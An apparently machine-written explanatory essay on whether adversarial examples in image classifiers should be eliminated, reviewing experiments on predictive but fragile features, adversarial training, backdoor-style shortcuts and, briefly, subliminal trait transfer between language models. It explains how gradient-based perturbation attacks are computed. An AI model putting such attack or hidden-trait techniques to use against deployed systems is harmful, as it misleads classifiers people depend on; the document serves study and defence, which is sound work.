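# Should adversarial examples be eliminated if the features behind them are predictive?

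## What adversarial examples are and why removing them is disputed

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, while people still judge it as before. Researchers have studied the effect mostly in image classifiers, which give pictures labels such as "dog" or "truck". In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave a widely cited example. They took a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then added a noise-like pattern, too faint to stop a person from seeing the same panda, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

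No value in the picture changed by more than 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. As KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* points out, the change is made to the finer 32-bit numbers that the network receives and is too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture.

Goodfellow and colleagues calculated the pattern from the network itself. For each value in the picture, they computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, then moved every value by the same tiny amount in the direction that increased the error. The effect is large because the tiny amounts add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight of average size m and sums the results. Moving every value by ε in its worst direction shifts the sum by εmn. With 150,000 values, an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the shift is 10.5, although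 no single value has changed noticeably. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out in the sum.

### What the attacker may change

The researcher decides beforehand how to measure a change and how large it can be while still counting as small. The measure is called a norm, and the limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). Under the L-infinity norm, no single pixel value may change by more than ε, though all of them may change at once. Under the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squares of the changes may not exceed ε, so an attacker can make larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to many.

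The size of the budget matters. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that if brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker with an L-infinity budget above 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could be expected to label correctly. Norms also don't cover every attack. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, list attacks that place a visible patch in the scene and "unrestricted" attacks that replace the whole picture with another that people read the same way.

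Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. A better attack can only lower this figure.

### A defect to repair, 2013 to 2018

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a label of their choosing, and made AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". About half of a set of handwritten digits were still classified correctly with so much random noise that people could hardly read them, but none were after adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large.

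They were more surprised that the changes transferred. Pictures altered to fool one network often fooled others with a different design or others trained on separate data, though one would expect the pattern that fools a network to depend on how that network happened to train. Szegedy and colleagues described the networks as having "blind spots". Goodfellow and colleagues more harshly compared such classifiers to a "Potemkin village", a façade that holds up on natural pictures but fails on slightly altered ones. They attributed the flaw to the models' largely linear behaviour and saw an opportunity to fix it.

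At first, training on adversarial examples did not seem to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of clean and attacked digits, its error on ordinary digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network trained this way misclassified 17.9% of attacked digits, compared with 89.4% for a network of the same kind without such training.

Security was another reason to want a fix. An OpenAI explainer described a classifier that labelled a printed and re-photographed picture of a washer as "safe", and warned that attackers could target autonomous vehicles. But defences tended to fail. Defensive distillation had seemed to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, until *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three new attacks that succeeded against it every time.

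Mądry and colleagues started from the other end, by writing down what a robust model would have to achieve:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

In the inner problem, the attacker takes an input x with correct label y and searches the set S of allowed changes for the δ that maximizes the loss L, a measure of how wrong the model is. In the outer problem, the trainer looks for the model parameters θ that minimize the average of these worst-case losses. In practice, the trainer attacks each picture in a batch with several small steps, bringing the total change back within S after each step, then updates the parameters on the attacked pictures and repeats. This is called adversarial training, and it remains the standard example of training for robustness.

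The formula gives a guarantee only if the attack finds the worst case. To check whether their attack does, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and it kept reaching nearly the same loss. That is decent evidence that it does, though such attacks could still miss a rare and much worse point.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, the widened network that Mądry and colleagues tested reached 95.2% standard accuracy with ordinary training. Adversarial training, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 allowed per pixel, lowered that to 87.3% and gave a robust accuracy of 45.8%. The researchers called the robustness "still far from satisfactory" and expected larger networks to improve it.

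### Useful features that a small change can reverse

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) claims that models are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they respond to patterns that really do predict the label, and doubts that this vulnerability is a malfunction. According to the paper, earlier work tended to view adversarial examples as aberrations produced by high-dimensional geometry or by chance fluctuations in the training data.

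Their definitions make this precise. A feature f is any function that turns an input into a number. It could measure how furry a picture is, or something for which nobody has a word. They rescale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1, and write the two possible labels as y = 1 and y = −1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ge\rho,$$

that is, if it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

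$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma,$$

so that the agreement survives, on average, even when an attacker picks the most damaging change from the allowed set Δ. A non-robust feature, in the sense that matters here, passes the first test and fails the second.

A small invented example shows how the two tests can give different results. It has equal numbers of cats (y = 1) and dogs (y = −1), each described by two measurements, and an attacker can shift either measurement by up to 0.1. The first measurement, say ear shape, is 1 or −1 and equals y for 90% of the animals. The second, a faint fur texture, is only 0.05 or −0.05 but has the same sign as y for 95% of them. The errors in the two measurements are independent. Rescaling the texture to variance 1 multiplies it by 20, so the attacker's maximum shift of 0.1 becomes 2.

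| | Ear shape | Fur texture |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, E[y·f(x)] | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 |
| Usefulness under attack | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 |
| Standard accuracy if used alone | 90% | 95% |
| Robust accuracy if used alone | 90% | 0% |

A classifier trained purely for accuracy should follow the texture whenever it conflicts with ear shape, because the texture is right more often. It scores 95% on untouched animals and 0% under attack. Adversarial training pushes the classifier towards ear shape, which lowers its accuracy on untouched animals by five points but raises its accuracy under attack to 90%. If the attack budget is cut to 0.01, the texture's usefulness under attack becomes 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and it counts as robust. So a feature is non-robust only relative to a set of allowed changes.

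The definitions are loose in two ways. First, a feature counts as "useful" if it predicts the label in the data at hand. If the cats in a collection all sit indoors, a feature that detects carpets is useful, but it is a shortcut that fails once conditions change. Second, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, a feature can be a hybrid of a robust, predictive part and a fragile part that carries no information about the label. Such a hybrid can count as useful and non-robust, even though nothing predictive in it is fragile. They answer that their experiments rule out hybrids as the explanation, because the networks learned to classify ordinary pictures from patterns that only small perturbations had introduced.

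If they are right, adversarial training makes a model ignore evidence and so may make it less accurate. This loss is not inevitable, since Ilyas and colleagues also describe data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists but ordinary training fails to find it.

The claim also doesn't cover every adversarial example. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed some that reflect aberrations in the classifier rather than any property of the data. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted this but replied that fixing the bugs would not remove the vulnerability that comes from useful features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival account. It attributes the vulnerability to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions,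 so the features interfere with one another. In that study, adversarial training altered superposition in both toy models and ResNet18, a real image classifier. However, the study altered superposition to control robustness only in the toy models, so the origin of the vulnerability in full-sized networks is still an open question.

### Fragile, unnoticed, uninterpretable

Much of the argument conflates three properties that can occur separately. A feature may be easy to alter with a small perturbation, the change may go unnoticed by people, and the pattern may be uninterpretable, meaning that people who look straight at it cannot say what it is. Ilyas and colleagues infer uninterpretability from fragility when they call non-robust features "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but that inference needs an argument.

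There are counterexamples in both directions. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, then attacked it by changing each pixel value by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. People can see a change of that size and still read the digits, but the added pattern did not look to them as if it had anything to do with 3s and 7s.

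Some of what people overlook in an adversarial image is interpretable once it is isolated. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the perturbations several networks yield for the same picture cancels the noise and reveals shapes that people can recognise, in one case a frog. Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, likewise observed that perturbations designed to fool more models at once sometimes look more meaningful to people.

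A feature that people cannot recognise or interpret might still be robust. For example, people might have no word for a statistic spread over a whole image, yet it could take a large change to the image to reverse it. Adversarial training would not stop a model from using such a feature. Human perception enters the definitions only through the allowed changes, which researchers choose as a rough stand-in for "looks the same".

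### What "eliminate" can mean

Eliminating adversarial examples usually means training the model to stop relying on features that an attacker can flip. This can discard predictive information, because the trained model no longer uses those features even when nobody is attacking it.

Engineers can also leave the model as it is and defend the system around it. Akhtar and colleagues count as defences both detectors, which flag suspicious inputs, and image processing that tries to cancel the perturbation before the classifier receives the picture. A detector leaves the classifier with all its features, but it raises false alarms and misses some attacks. A filter that smooths away an attacker's faint pattern may also smooth away faint natural ones. Image processing has also proved easy to evade. The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) recounts in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory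 of artefacts for deep learning* that de-noising and rotation worked against some early attacks of the panda type, until researchers found attacks that survive them.

An organisation can instead restrict where it uses a model that is vulnerable to adversarial examples. It might not use one at a face-recognition gate, where people have a motive to cheat, but still use one on a telescope archive that no attacker can tamper with. This doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, but the gate needs a different system.

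People who disagree about whether to eliminate adversarial vulnerability tend to take one of three positions. Some would remove non-robust features, even if accuracy falls, because they think a classifier should rely on patterns that an attacker cannot easily reverse. Others would keep them because they consider any pattern that predicts the label on new data to be evidence about the world, whether or not people can see it. Buckner suggests building a taxonomy of non-robust features to guide which ones scientists discard and which they keep. Besides real patterns and random noise, he allows for artefacts, which are systematic patterns that arise when an instrument or a model interacts with the world, such as lens flare in a camera. An artefact misleads people who do not know where it comes from, but those who do can use it as evidence. Weather forecasters, for example, use Doppler shifts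 to estimate how fast something is approaching.

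## Experiments that train networks on patterns people cannot see

The dispute over keeping or discarding non-robust features only matters if networks use them to classify images. Ilyas and colleagues could not identify such features directly inside a network, so they edited the training images. They removed the features a person would rely on, or made them misleading, and trained a new network on the edited images. Then they tested that network on ordinary photographs. If it did well, the edited images must still have contained information that helps classify ordinary ones.

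They did this on CIFAR-10 and on a restricted version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For the restricted version, they merged related classes into nine broad ones such as "dog", "bird" and "insect". Their baseline networks were ResNet-50s, a common image classifier design. On CIFAR-10 they mostly limited the attacker to an L2 distance of 0.5 from the original picture, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, each can change by a little over 2 brightness levels out of 255.

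### Rebuilding pictures from what a robust network uses

Ilyas and colleagues started from an adversarially trained network. Its penultimate layer turns a picture x into a list of numbers, g(x), and the final layer only weighs those numbers and adds them up. Everything the network goes by is therefore in g(x). For each training picture x, they picked another training picture at random and changed its pixels over 1,000 small steps, until its list came as close as they could get it to the list for x:

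$$\min_{x_r}\;\lVert g(x_r)-g(x)\rVert_2$$

Ilyas and colleagues gave the resulting picture, x_r, the label of x. They chose the starting picture without regard to that label, so whatever remains of it can't predict the label on average. Only the features that the robust network responds to predict the label, provided that the 1,000 steps leave all other features unchanged, which the researchers assume. They call this set of pictures "robustified". As a control, they built another set in the same way from an ordinarily trained network.

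| CIFAR-10 training pictures and method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original pictures, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt from the ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

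Networks given ordinary training withstood some attacks if they learned from the robustified pictures, but almost none if they learned from the originals. So the training method alone can't explain the vulnerability. Engstrom and colleagues call the robustified set a counterexample to any claim that a standard part of training causes vulnerability whatever the dataset. The results also held when the new network had a different design from the one that supplied g, so the pictures were not simply a way of copying one network's weights.

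However, the network is much less robust than an adversarially trained one. Ilyas and colleagues attribute part of the gap to differences between the rebuilt pictures and natural ones. At a perturbation budget of 0.25, the network's robust accuracy was 62.5% on rebuilt test pictures and 48.3% on natural ones.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment with AutoAttack, a more reliable collection of attacks, and measured 18.9% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5. They also found that the figure depends heavily on the training routine. It was 19.5% with the usual random flips and crops and 8.2% without them. The pictures were the same in both cases, so the data alone can't explain the robustness, and Engstrom and colleagues had already said they did not claim that it did. More recently, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*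 (2026) again reports nontrivial robust accuracy after ordinary training on robustified pictures. Editing the data seems to give some robustness, but far less than adversarial training does.

### Pictures whose labels look wrong

The robustified set shows what happens when fragile features are mostly removed. Ilyas and colleagues also built the opposite kind of set, with pictures in which only fragile features predict the correct label.

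They took a picture, say of a cat, and chose a target class, say "deer". They searched for the change, within the allowed size, that made an ordinarily trained network most confident that the picture showed a deer, then labeled the altered picture "deer". To a person, it still plainly shows a cat and the label looks wrong. After doing this to the whole training set, they trained a new network from scratch on only these seemingly mislabeled pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

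In one version, the researchers chose the target class at random for each picture, so the visible content was unrelated to the label. In the other, they altered every picture of a given class towards the next class in the list, so all the cats were labelled "deer". The visible content then predicted the training label perfectly, but a network that learned to rely on it would call ordinary cats deer and score close to 0% on the test.

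| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% on CIFAR-10 and, with classes of equal size, 11% on restricted ImageNet.

The random-target result is hard to reconcile with the view that adversarial changes exploit meaningless quirks of one network. If the change that turned a cat into a "deer" had nothing to do with real deer, a new network could have learned it perfectly and still failed to recognize photographs of real deer. Chance patterns in the training set don't explain the result either, because the network was tested on new pictures.

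The fixed-target version addresses the subtler worry that the attack adds a faint trace of something visible, such as a slightly more deer-like outline, and that the new network learns from this trace. With fixed targets, the visible features already in the picture outweigh any such trace, and learning from them would lead the network to the wrong labels on ordinary images.

A control experiment supports this reading. Ilyas and colleagues remade the fixed-target pictures, using a robust network to compute the changes so that they should contain few fragile features. A network trained on these pictures scored 5.8% on the true labels, but 65.5% when they also shifted the test labels by one class, so that a cat counted as "deer". It had learned the visible rule. The network trained on pictures made from an ordinary network scored 43.7% on true labels and 16.2% on shifted ones, so it mostly followed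 the fragile patterns even though a consistent visible rule was available.

### Why attacks transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues were surprised that a picture altered to fool one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues explain that the fragile features are in the data, so two networks trained on similar pictures tend to learn many of the same ones. A change that flips such a feature in one network then flips it in the other.

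This implies that a network design that learns a lot from the fixed-target pictures, which Ilyas and colleagues made by attacking a ResNet-50, is good at picking up the features the ResNet-50 uses. Attacks computed on the ResNet-50 should therefore fool it often. They tested five designs, and the ones that learned more from the pictures were also fooled more often by these attacks. The evidence is limited because there were only five designs and they differ in other ways too, but the experiment could have contradicted the prediction.

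In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test set from the penultimate layer of various networks, using the method described above, and tested how well a separate, ordinarily trained network classified the results. It classified 58.3% of the images correctly when they were built from another ordinary network, and 79.9% when they were built from a network with very light adversarial training, at a budget of 1/16. The features of ordinary networks are thus only partly shared, and slightly more robust features are shared more widely. Attacks meant to produce a chosen wrong label also transferred far better when they were computed on a slightly robust network. The most fragile features may therefore not account for most of the transfer.

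### Attacks that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran showed that some attacks have no useful feature behind them. An ordinary attack changes the picture in whatever way raises the network's confidence in the target class. If the aim is to turn a dog into a plane, the attack may make the picture a little bluer, since planes usually appear against the sky, and that is a real clue. To get rid of such clues, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design from different random starting points, f₁ to f₁₀, and searched for a change δ that minimizes

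$$L(f,\,x+\delta,\,t)\;+\;\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,\,x+\delta,\,y).$$

The first term is small when the network under attack, f, gives the target label t, and the second is small when the ten other networks still give the correct label y. Changing a pattern that all the networks use would affect the other ten too, so the attack has to rely on peculiarities of f.

With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, Nakkiran's attack succeeded against f 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for an ordinary attack. But on a freshly trained network of the same design, it produced the target label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the ordinary attack. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both attacks. Training on examples from the ordinary attack gave 23.7% accuracy on true labels, while training on examples from his attack gave 2.5%, and the network learned the visible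 rule instead.

Engstrom and colleagues accept that such bugs exist, since their thesis requires only that some adversarial examples come from useful features. They also see Nakkiran's result as further support for their account of transfer. His attacks don't transfer between networks, and a new network trained on his pictures learns nothing from them, which fits the trend they had found across network designs.

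That is a fair answer, but it doesn't establish how much of a network's vulnerability comes from bugs and how much from non-robust features. This matters for whether to remove the vulnerability, because removing a bug loses no information. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* makes the same distinction, using the term "adversarial bugs" for attacks that don't directly use non-robust features.

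In Nakkiran's other example, the vulnerability has no benefit. The pictures are all white or all black, with a little noise in the pixels, and 10% of them have the wrong label. If white is 1 and black is −1, a simple rule that adds up the pixels withstands any L-infinity change of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of only 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test picture. To fit the wrong labels, the network's output has to change sharply over very short distances. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

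He also argues from cases like this that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart, which agrees with it on all natural data and differs only on altered inputs. On this view, every dataset contains "non-robust features" as Ilyas and colleagues define them, so finding them tells us little about the data. He has a point, and it means their argument depends mainly on the experiments, because a feature that agrees with a robust one on natural pictures and fails elsewhere would not by itself let a new network learn from mislabelled pictures.

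### How large the effect is

Later runs of the fixed-target experiment on CIFAR-10 agree with the original in direction more than in size.

| Fixed-target pictures made with | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack, L2 budget 0.5 (Ilyas and colleagues) | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Ordinary attack, L2 budget 2.5 (Nakkiran) | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Ordinary attack, L-infinity budget 8/255 (Nakkiran) | 23.7% | 40.4% |
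| Ordinary L2 attack (Springer and colleagues) | 21.9% | not given |
| Non-transferring attack, L2 budget 2.5 (Nakkiran) | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The basic finding has replicated, since all four runs with ordinary attacks beat guessing and a network that used only visible content would do worse than guessing. But two of the four got about half the original accuracy. With random targets, Springer and colleagues got 46.8%, compared with 63.3% for Ilyas and colleagues. The networks, budgets and training settings differ, and nobody has worked out which of these explains the gap.

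In their reply to Nakkiran, Engstrom and colleagues stress that networks trained on the fixed-target pictures follow the fragile patterns more than the visible ones. That was true of their own run, but in Nakkiran's L-infinity run the network followed the visible patterns more, 40.4% to 23.7%. How much a network relies on fragile features seems to depend on the attack used to plant them.

The experiment also implies that fragile features are easy to forge, even if they are real evidence of what a picture shows. Nakkiran works this out by swapping the labels around. Suppose someone alters every training picture imperceptibly but leaves the labels correct, for example by moving each cat slightly towards "deer" while still calling it a cat. A network trained on these pictures learns that the fragile signs of a deer mean "cat", and it will then call ordinary deer cats. Nakkiran infers from the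 original figures that it would give the shifted label 43.7% of the time. A person checking the training set would see nothing wrong.

### Learning from another network's mistakes

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argued that the surprising result has little to do with adversarial changes. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, reaching 63.1% test accuracy, and had it label the training pictures. He then removed every picture it had labelled correctly, which left 18,768 unaltered pictures, all wrongly labelled. A new network trained on these alone reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

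Wallace's explanation is distillation, which means training one network to imitate the answers of another. The wrong labels come from a network already trained on correctly labelled pictures, so its errors reveal what it has learned. In another experiment, Wallace trained a network to read handwritten digits and then used it to label pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A second network, trained only on the clothes and these labels, read handwritten digits with 91% accuracy.

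Engstrom and colleagues accept most of Wallace's account but deny that it undermines their claim. A first network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so call a horse in a field a frog. A second network trained on that mistake learns that green suggests "frog", which is often right. The second network has therefore learned a useful feature, as they had claimed happens with the adversarial pictures. They add that Nakkiran's pictures are a problem for Wallace's account. The first network assigns the target labels to those pictures just as confidently, so they too record its answers, yet a second network learns nothing useful from them.

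Distillation explains how the information got into the mislabelled pictures, but that information could still reflect a real pattern. Wallace does give one example in which it doesn't. He gave random labels to 32 points in a plane, trained a small network to fit them, and trained a second network on adversarial versions of the points with the wrong labels. The second network classified 23 of the original 32 correctly, although the data contained no pattern. But he tested it on the same 32 points that the first network had memorized. The CIFAR-10 test uses photographs that neither network has trained on, so memorized points don't help there.

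Engstrom and colleagues welcomed a demonstration by other researchers that networks can classify pictures from the high-frequency component alone, which is the fine variation between neighbouring pixels that remains when a filter removes the smooth shading. Such pictures look meaningless to people. This evidence avoids the objection because it involves no attack and no earlier network to distil. It shows that natural pictures contain predictive patterns that people overlook, but not that attacks exploit those patterns.

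A more recent finding about language models seems at first to support Wallace. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues made a model like owls and then had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to like owls, although the numbers don't refer to owls. So a model can pick up a trait from another model's data even if the data contains no pattern about the trait's subject. If the same thing happened in the image experiments, the new network might be acquiring the old one's abilities without learning anything that is in the pictures.

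But Cloud and colleagues did not observe the effect when the two models came from different base models, so it seems to depend on both models starting from the same or nearly the same weights. In the image experiments, the learning also worked across different network designs, which cannot share starting weights. Subliminal learning therefore makes the general worry more credible but does not explain the image results.

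### Traces of visible features and hybrids

Gabriel Goh raised two more specific objections. For the first, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured how much a network could learn from the mislabelled pictures through robust features alone. Goh took the ten features of a robust linear classifier, whose robustness he could verify by calculation, and trained a new linear classifier on only those features. Its test accuracy was 23.5% on the random-target pictures, well above chance, and 6.8% on the fixed-target pictures, below chance. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that figure is for restricted ImageNet. The total for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, so the leakage is a larger share of the total than he suggests. He also notes that a more complex set of robust features might reveal more leakage.

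In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues use an example to show why the random-target and fixed-target sets behave differently. Take a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and let the attacker shift it by 0.1. With random targets, the feature is unrelated to the assigned label until the attack pushes it 0.1 towards that label. The average of label times feature rises from 0 to 0.1, a weak but correct association that a network can learn from. With fixed targets, every cat is labelled "dog" and the average starts at −1. The attack only raises it to −0.9, so a network that used the feature would learn the reverse association. The fixed-target result is therefore the one to rely on, and Goh agrees that fragile features plausibly account for most of it.

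In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh asked what a useful, fragile feature might consist of. He kept to linear features, which multiply each pixel by a weight and add up the results. With weights a and pictures shifted to have mean zero, such a feature is

$$f(x)=\frac{a^{\top}x}{\lVert a\rVert_\Sigma},\qquad \lVert a\rVert_\Sigma=\sqrt{a^{\top}\Sigma a},\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb{E}[xx^{\top}].$$

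The denominator is the standard deviation of the weighted sum over natural pictures, so f has variance 1. Because f is linear, an attack δ simply adds f(δ), whatever the picture. The usefulness of the feature under attack therefore splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]=\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\lVert a\rVert_*}{\lVert a\rVert_\Sigma}.$$

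The first part is the feature's ordinary usefulness, and the second is how much an attacker can reduce it. The dual norm, ‖a‖\*, is the length of the weight vector a for an L2 attack and the sum of the absolute weights for an L-infinity attack, the same sum that made tiny changes add up in the panda example. A feature is fragile when its weights are large compared with how much the weighted sum varies across natural pictures.

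Goh broke the pictures of trucks and frogs in CIFAR-10 down into their main directions of variation and treated each direction as a feature. The fine-grained directions were less robust and less useful, and no single direction was both very useful and very fragile. He had to combine directions to get features of that kind, and he found two ways to do it.

He called one kind "ensembles". To build one, he discarded every direction above a certain level of robustness and added up the rest, giving each the sign that made it agree with the label. Each direction predicts the label only weakly, but their errors partly cancel, so the sum is useful. It is still fragile because an attacker can shift the input along all of these directions at once.

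The other kind, "containments", mix a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that such hybrids exist. In the previous section's invented example, the ear-shape measurement has a usefulness of 0.8, or 0.7 under attack. Suppose a new feature adds to it 50 times the value of a faint speckle that has a standard deviation of 0.01 and no connection with the label. The sum has a standard deviation of √1.25, or about 1.12, so its usefulness is 0.8/1.12, or about 0.72. An attacker who can shift both measurements by 0.1 reduces this by 0.1 × 51/1.12, or about 4.6, to about −3.8. By the definition, the sum is a useful, non-robust feature. But its predictive power comes entirely from the ears, and the speckle causes nearly all its fragility, so a better classifier would drop the speckle and lose no predictive power.

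Removing fragile features loses information if they are ensembles but not if they are containments. The definition used by Ilyas and colleagues covers both kinds, but their fixed-target experiment can help distinguish them. If an attack changes only the speckle, the new network learns to read labels from the speckle, which means nothing in ordinary pictures, and learns to associate the ears with the wrong class. It should then do no better than guessing on ordinary pictures. Networks in the experiment reached 43.7% accuracy, which is better than guessing, so containments can't be the whole explanation. They may still account for part of the vulnerability, because the result shows only that some of the fragile features are ensembles. Goh regards finding a definition that separates the two as an open problem, and Buckner later built on Goh's distinction in asking which features suit science.

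### Fragile parts of visible patterns

Springer and colleagues proposed that many fragile features respond to small parts of patterns that people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose, rather than to separate statistical oddities of the dataset. They call such features "entangled" with robust ones.

To test this, they trained networks on mislabelled pictures, as Ilyas and colleagues did, so that the networks should learn only fragile features. They then tested the networks on robustified pictures, in which only robust features should predict the label. If fragile and robust features respond to unrelated patterns, the networks should do no better than chance.

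On CIFAR-10, the network trained with random targets scored between 21% and 23% on the robustified pictures, about twice the rate of guessing, but Goh's leakage could explain that. The network trained with fixed targets, which controls for leakage, scored between 11% and 14%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. But on a nine-class version of ImageNet with small pictures, the fixed-target network scored between 22% and 24%, about twice the rate of guessing. The visible features should have lowered its score, so Springer and colleagues treat these figures as a lower limit on the effect.

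The ImageNet result is decent evidence for some entanglement, but the CIFAR-10 result is weak. Both assume that the robustified images contain no leftover fragile features, which again means assuming that the rebuilding steps leave other features unchanged. If Springer and colleagues are right, some features that look alien are parts of familiar ones, and a person might recognise them in context. On the superposition account, the fragility may not even lie in the data.

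### Whether the features survive other kinds of training

Li and colleagues object to the word "useful", arguing that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways. Every network described so far learned by supervised training, in which it receives a label for each picture. They give the example of a backdoor, where an attacker adds a meaningless mark to all the training pictures with a certain label. The mark is very useful to a supervised network, though it has nothing to do with the objects in the pictures.

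They tried three ways of learning without labels. In contrastive learning, the network learns to give similar internal descriptions to two altered copies of the same picture. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in missing patches. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. After each kind of training, they froze the network, fitted a linear classifier to its internal description, and measured accuracy on ordinary test pictures. To make the methods comparable, they divided this accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached when trained on the original pictures. They called this ratio relative usefulness and judged a feature by its lowest ratio across these three methods and supervised training.

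On CIFAR-10, the worst ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. With contrastive learning, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.433. Non-robust features that Li and colleagues took from a contrastive network also transferred poorly to supervised learning, giving 60.0% accuracy in another contrastive network but only 18.7% in a supervised one. Similarly, a classifier that got 78.5% of unaltered pictures right still got 70.3% right under an attack computed from the contrastive training objective, but only 0.8% under an attack on the classification objective. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts" and not real features.

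This argument has some merit. Different methods should ideally be able to detect a pattern that really exists in the world, and the fragile features of supervised networks are clearly tied more closely to supervised training than Ilyas and colleagues had implied. But the test is harsher than it looks, for several reasons.

Li and colleagues used non-robust pictures of the rebuilt kind, made from an ordinary network, rather than the mislabelled kind. Almost everything visible in such a picture comes from the random starting picture, and the features that match the label are a faint change on top. A network that learns by filling in patches succeeds by reproducing what takes up most of the picture, which here is the irrelevant part. Training does little to make it keep a change of two brightness levels, however well that change predicts a label the network never sees. Contrastive learning makes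 heavy random changes to its pictures, which may wipe out faint patterns before the network can learn them. A low score could therefore mean that a method fails to pick up faint signals, not that those signals are useless for predicting the label.

The scores are also not that low. Guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy, so a ratio of 0.307 beats guessing for any method that gets more than a third of the pictures right when trained on unaltered ones. Judging a feature by its worst score would rule out plenty of good evidence, such as a medical test that detects one disease but no others.

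A feature's success across training methods is thus good evidence that it reflects something general, but its failure is much weaker evidence that it reflects nothing. Li and colleagues' own ablation supports this. When they reduced the contrastive objective to its simplest form, the attack lowered the classifier's accuracy to 33.2%, which suggests that the methods differ only in degree. The backdoor comparison is still right in one respect, because planted marks and fragile features both predict labels in the data at hand, and supervised accuracy alone can't distinguish them.

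### From labelled photographs to science

There is strong evidence that image benchmarks contain features that are predictive but fragile. On CIFAR-10, however, these features mostly duplicate information that people can already see. A network can reach 43.7% or 63.3% accuracy on fragile features alone, yet adversarial training at a budget of 0.5, which discourages their use, lowered standard accuracy only from 95.3% to 90.8%. Most of the information in the fragile features must therefore also be available from sturdier ones.

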